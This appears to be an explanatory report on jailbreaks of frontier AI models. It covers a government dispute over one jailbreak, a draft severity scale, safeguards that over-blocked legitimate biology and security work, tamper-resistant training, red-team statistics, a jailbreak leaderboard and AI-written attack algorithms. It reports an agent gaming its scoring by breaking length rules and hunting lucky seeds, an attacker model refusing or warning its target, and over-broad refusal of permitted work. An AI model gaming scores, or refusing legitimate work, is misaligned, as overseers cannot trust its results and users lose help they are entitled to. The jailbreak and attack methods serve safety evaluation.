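Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws found with it were minor. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

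Moussouris denied that the Amazon researchers had bypassed anything that mattered. She wrote that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that no developer can remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter, as quoted by SC Media, described Mythos-class models as good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

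Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export limits on such models may sometimes be right. But he criticised the lack of clear rules and questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim, first reported by Axios, that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had worsened tensions with the White House.

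Most of this argument is about what the technique produced on code with known or planted flaws. Weaker models can find many such flaws, so the test could reveal little about abilities that only Fable has. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports testing the more important question of whether the same rewording would have got Fable to find flaws that no other public model can find. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique could never give them anything new.

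### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures:

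- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other public models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets and tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

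The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the capability score with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but it would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

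The scale supports Anthropic's argument about the Amazon finding. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero, so it didn't matter how easy the technique was to find or use. An official who treats any bypass as a warning about the safeguards would want to score the bypass separately.

The scale also becomes more lenient as models improve, because it compares each model with the others. Once several companies' models can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks that ability in one of them adds little to what attackers already have, and each company can cite the others' models to justify a lenient rating. Discoverability is hard to judge. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero, but nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't found it independently.

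Moussouris's criticism applies to the scale's starting point, because she doesn't consider a request to repair code a jailbreak. A score of zero would only partly answer her objection, since Anthropic later blocked the technique anyway. The company calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. It has invited researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and is forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In the Amazon case, 18 days passed between the directive and the announcement of the new classifier. Anthropic spent part of that time in talks with the government, and the model was offline throughout. A universal jailbreak of a model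 still in use would need a much faster fix.

### The cost in blocked work

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that defenders do this work every day. She expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, whereas attackers can use foreign and open models that US controls don't cover. The launch figure of 5% of sessions understates the burden on these defenders because it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology.

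In August, Anthropic reduced the blocks by retraining its biology classifier with rewritten rules. According to Anthropic, the number of biology requests that fell back to another model dropped by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Fable still rerouted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on it.

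Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust, which would mean the classifiers have become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. But a more lenient threshold would also reduce blocks, and only attacks on both versions could show which explanation is correct.

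### Current safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Fable 5.2 keeps the layered design. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the rerouting themselves.

Sending flagged cybersecurity requests to an old model makes sense, because sending them to an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would withhold little from an attacker. On a test of 1,829 published software flaws, the newer Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

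According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is open to organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity or life-science research. Vetting eases the base-rate problem that limits classifiers. If misuse is 100 times rarer among approved users, the evidence of misuse in a request must be about 100 times as strong to justify blocking it. This holds only if nobody steals or lends an approved account.

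The 30-day retention rule now has an exception, because some businesses need a guarantee that Anthropic stores none of their data. The company is building a system that would monitor prompts and replies stored on the customer's own computers. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without retention. The classifiers still screen their requests, but Anthropic can't review their records after an attack.

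OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but give only a small group of testers its full cybersecurity abilities, Fried reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and wrote working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

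OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists the company's layers of safeguards as training the model to behave well, isolating it during research, blocking harmful use and monitoring. InfoQ notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

An outside test of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows why testers should examine layers one at a time as well as together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation asked several versions of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening, including one with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. The versions with all safeguards on always refused, but an early version without the classifiers rarely did. Testing only with the classifiers on would have missed this failure of the model's own training, and an attack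 that got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

### When the weights are public

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals. Publishing the weights also defeats the layers that depend on the company's control of access:

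| Layer | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Stored records and closed accounts | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close. |
| Vetting for the less restricted version | Anyone can download the model and remove its restrictions. |
| Fixes after a new jailbreak | Old copies go on working without the fix. |

Developers of open models have therefore tried to build protection into the weights. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a user has to find that material and train the model on it to restore the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts but could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker can get around the filter by supplying the right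 documents or a search tool that finds them.

Filtering training data works less well for cybersecurity than for biology. Leaving out specialised papers on dangerous viruses takes away little of a model's general ability, but a model that can repair insecure code also has much of the knowledge needed to find the flaws.

Another method, tamper-resistant training, simulates the attacker's retraining while the developer trains the model. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

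$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{harmful}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

Here A(θ) is the model after a simulated attacker has retrained it, L measures its errors on useful or harmful tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two kinds of task. The developer wants few errors on useful tasks and many on harmful ones, even after the retraining. This is adversarial training with an attacker who changes the weights instead of the input, and it has a similar weakness. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method of this kind that withstood many retraining attacks, but later that year Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the retraining could defeat it.

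Public models also limit what safeguards on a closed model can achieve. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. Once an open model matches a closed one at hacking, attackers don't need to jailbreak the closed one, so its safeguards mostly affect legitimate users.

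## Red-teaming and the measured cost of breaking a model

An attacker can pick whichever model is easiest to break, as long as it is capable enough for the job. Developers and outside groups therefore try to measure how hard each model is to break. They do this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are less conclusive, and how much they show depends on how many the testers tried and how they chose them.

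### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were high enough to push this chance below 5%, a run of n failures would be surprising, so testers can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The highest value they can't rule out is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, the success rate is therefore at most about 0.3%. That sounds low, but an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

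$$1-(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 95\%$$

However many attempts testers make, if all of them fail, the testers still can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker who makes the same number of attempts will succeed at least once.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | almost certain |
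| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, testers need about 58 failed attacks for every attempt the attacker can make. If a company closes accounts after ten blocked attempts, testers need about 580 failed attacks to cover one account. To cover an attacker with 1,000 attempts, they need about 58,000.

The bound also covers only attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, which excludes attacks from someone who adapts to the target. Rewordings of one trick tend to fail together, so a thousand of them count for far fewer than a thousand independent attempts and provide no evidence about other tricks.

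### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compared the safeguards of leading models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The others change the form of the request, follow up on the model's reply, or add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

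The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. All the attacks were static, because running a search against each model would have cost too much at this scale.

The team wrote 360 requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded in a domain, they tested it on 24 more there, and if half of those succeeded too, they tested it on all 72. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

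| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model, and they mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently.

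A newer model was not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

### What the dollar figures measure

Each price in the table is an average, equal to what FAR.AI spent testing the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Grok 4.5's 63 jailbreaks at $58 each therefore imply spending of about $3,700. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone.

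The announcement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, but the technical report contradicts this. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 figure if it was universal in any one domain, and most of those found by random search worked in only one. The team found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues estimate this attacker's cost separately, as

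$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot r$$

Here c̄ is the price of one query. The attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and extends the test to 103 requests for the share s̄ that do well. That is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. V is the number of combinations and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries V/W combinations on average for each one that passes. The factor r raises the cost if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other and so amount to fewer separate weaknesses.

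Excluding biology, this estimate puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models stay in the same order, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, and is now the most expensive of the four, at $206. The dollar figures are therefore useful for comparing models but much less useful as estimates of what a jailbreak actually costs.

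If no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, the zero-success bound again, and get $14,200. This is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search through these techniques. Even if the average were $14,200, about 63% of attackers would find one for less, because a few very long searches pull the average up. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 both get $14,200 in biology.

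An attacker using other methods might spend far less. In Franco (2026), *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, automated attackers pursued 7,826 harmful goals on Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. The models resisted most attacks, and static disguises almost never worked. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over several attempts, and FAR.AI left out this kind of attack.

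### How the grader affects the count

A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the replies on how fully they complied, whether they addressed the request and how much of the expected harmful content they contained. To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 replies by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If a jailbreak really works on a share α of requests, the grader will on average report

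$$0.764\,\alpha+0.023\,(1-\alpha)$$

α has to be about 98% for this to reach 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes and made no false alarms. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% and fail to qualify. They can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten combinations did qualify in biology on Grok 4.3. The grader probably misses fewer successes when the answers are detailed, as they are with the best jailbreaks. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that those models are safe there.

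The error rates may be too low. Staff rechecked the 84 replies where they and the grader had disagreed, and changed 18 of their own labels to match the grader's. They did not recheck the replies where both had agreed, and doing so could only have revealed more errors.

The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are more reliable. Staff checked 100 replies each from the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after a second review.

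### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if nobody can readily find a combination of these techniques that reliably gets it to give harmful help. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so passing it proves little. Failing it is more informative, because other companies already run defences that stop the attacks it covers, including input and output classifiers, monitors that check the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal activations.

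All 360 requests are harmful, so the ranking doesn't measure over-refusal. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed the screen that had been blocking almost all biology questions. Fable 5's biology result therefore shows what a very broad screen can achieve, but doesn't reflect how much that screen hindered biologists.

### Open models with weak safeguards

In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, refused every plain harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Someone had posted the quickest one on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked unchanged.

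The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy to write many of the leaderboard's test requests.

The danger also depends on what a model can do once someone has broken it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, another open Chinese model, and found that its safeguards do not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. But according to NIST, the US centre's parent agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The same weakness in a stronger model would therefore help an attacker more.

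### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute has also measured robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given in December 2025, reported these times:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, on the same model | 10 minutes (other requests) | about 5 hours (biology) |
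| The latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute had broken every model it had tried. Davies attributes the progress more to investment in particular safeguards, such as classifiers and extra training, than to models becoming more intelligent. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The gap between biology and other topics on the same model also supports this, because the model is equally intelligent in both cases.

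Davies calls hours a rough metric. The 10-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it partly reflects what was already public rather than how hard the model was to break. The experts also improve with practice, so seven hours in late 2025 may represent more resistance than seven hours a year earlier. These times are now a year old, but later results from automated attackers fit Davies's expectation that attacks would become more sophisticated as defences improved.

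### Automated attackers and algorithms written by AI

Automated attackers can make many more attempts than people, but their results depend heavily on the method. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, which follows the model's gradients, with TAP, in which a language model writes attacks in plain language and builds on the best ones. The comparison used 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG used the model's weights and TAP used only its replies.

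GCG did no worse when Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient with random token choices, so the gradient was evidently of little use here. A tester who used only GCG would have found the model about twice as robust as it was against TAP.

A stronger attacking model made the largest difference when the same attack text had to work on many tasks. Against GPT-5, such attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. The 4.7% rate understates the risk, because for 30% of the pairs, at least one of four separate runs succeeded.

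In these studies, a language model writes the attacks, but *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents write the algorithms that search for attacks. An agent such as Claude Code received the code and results of more than 30 published methods, all of which need access to the target's weights. It wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget, studied the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

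The agent's first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 new harmful requests past it, and the agent's best got 80%. In another experiment, the agent developed its methods by making unrelated models produce random strings of tokens. One of these methods succeeded in every test on the larger Meta-SecAlign model, while the best published method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. The injection only had to make the model write one word, which is much easier than making an agent misuse its tools.

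The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when it had GCG and internet access but not the library of methods. In one run, when it ran out of real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the attack string longer than the rules allowed and by searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its score in training but not on new requests. People therefore still have to define the goal and check the results, though the search needs much less human skill than before.

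Automated attackers already outperform people in some settings, as GPT-Red did in OpenAI's recreated contest, but FAR.AI's expert did far better than random search using the same set of techniques. Neither comparison shows whether people or automated attackers would be first to find an entirely new kind of attack.

### When a failed attack looks like a strong defence

A low attack success rate may mean only that the attack was faulty. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, its safety training interfered. About 47% of its searches ended with an empty text or a refusal instead of an attack, and rewording its instructions reduced this to about 23%. Sometimes it also warned the target that what followed was a malicious injection. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have mistaken these failures for resistance by the target.

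Dhouib and colleagues state in their threat model that they consider only static attacks, so they don't overstate RAISED's robustness. They also measure how many user tasks the agent completes while under attack, because an agent that stops working will resist every injection. On Gemma, a newer version of the PromptGuard filter cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%.

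Graders can also overcount successes. The judge that guided Hofer and colleagues' attacks never missed a success, but on GPT-5 only 29.4% of the successes it reported were real. It would have put the success rate at about 20% when the true rate was about 6%. Hofer and colleagues avoided this error in their results by using a program to check whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money.

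The definition of success can matter even more. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models and reported a 62.3% success rate for requests in disguised wording. That figure includes partly harmful answers, and their judge rated only 7.1% of responses fully harmful.

Old tests also stop being informative. Kurakin and colleagues judge that static prompt injections have not worked on leading models since mid-2025, and that the attacks from Gray Swan's human contest have almost stopped working too. But their own agent swarm still broke every model they tested.

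Replacing the old tests is difficult because most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse. The only open one that Kurakin and colleagues could run broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own attacker broke 6. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, and that a good one is much harder to design because it must work on any defence without access to the weights.

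### The case for more red-teaming

Red-teaming is useful mainly when developers act on the results. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* credits the organisation's reports with prompting OpenAI and Google to fix problems in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies tend to compare each new model only with their own previous one, so testing by outsiders also lets buyers and governments compare companies. *Claudini* argues that nobody should believe a claim of robustness until the defence has survived attacks developed by AI agents.

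However, automated search may find flaws faster than developers can fix them. If about 6% of the 100 million possible combinations work on Grok 4.5, as in the random sample, then blocking the 63 that FAR.AI found would leave about six million. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why developers have to fix the underlying weakness instead of blocking jailbreaks one by one. FAR.AI expects developers to use such combinations as training data, which a program can easily generate. This should help mostly against known techniques, because training on a fixed set of attacks has a poor record against attackers who adapt.

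Publishing a flaw can help attackers before the developer has fixed it. FAR.AI sent its full report to the companies first and removed the details from the public version. *Claudini* released all its code, reasoning that the code works only with access to a model's weights. That requirement protects closed models but not open ones.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can provide more testing without more staff and attract a wider range of people than a company's own team, but participants' failed attempts are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's first bounty for Constitutional Classifiers, a single full prize of $15,000, spread over all the hours participants spent, would have come to about $3 an hour, which is unlikely to attract many professionals. It is also hard to tell from the hours how many different ideas people tried, and the zero-success bound can't be applied without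 that number. The $15,000 prize is hardly comparable with FAR.AI's $14,200, which covers the cost of queries but not the attacker's labour or the tools FAR.AI had already built.

### Whether weak security is a choice

FAR.AI concludes from its leaderboard that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". But when the government suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it did not expect to stop every jailbreak.

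The two positions are compatible because they concern different attackers. FAR.AI tested known techniques that other companies already block, and its case is strong for those. Two companies stopped all 1,500 combinations while two others let dozens or hundreds through, and by Davies's figures, investment raised the time needed to break a model from minutes to hours. Anthropic meant every attacker, including skilled ones who adapt, and no developer has yet shown that it can stop them all. FAR.AI itself wrote in 2025 that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

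The word "choice" also makes the decision sound easier than it is. Developers had spent more than a year working on layered safeguards for the best-defended models in the test, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked a good deal of legitimate work. A company that publishes its model's weights can't use most of those layers. It can still choose to test for public jailbreaks before release, and a 15-minute test would have caught the one that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
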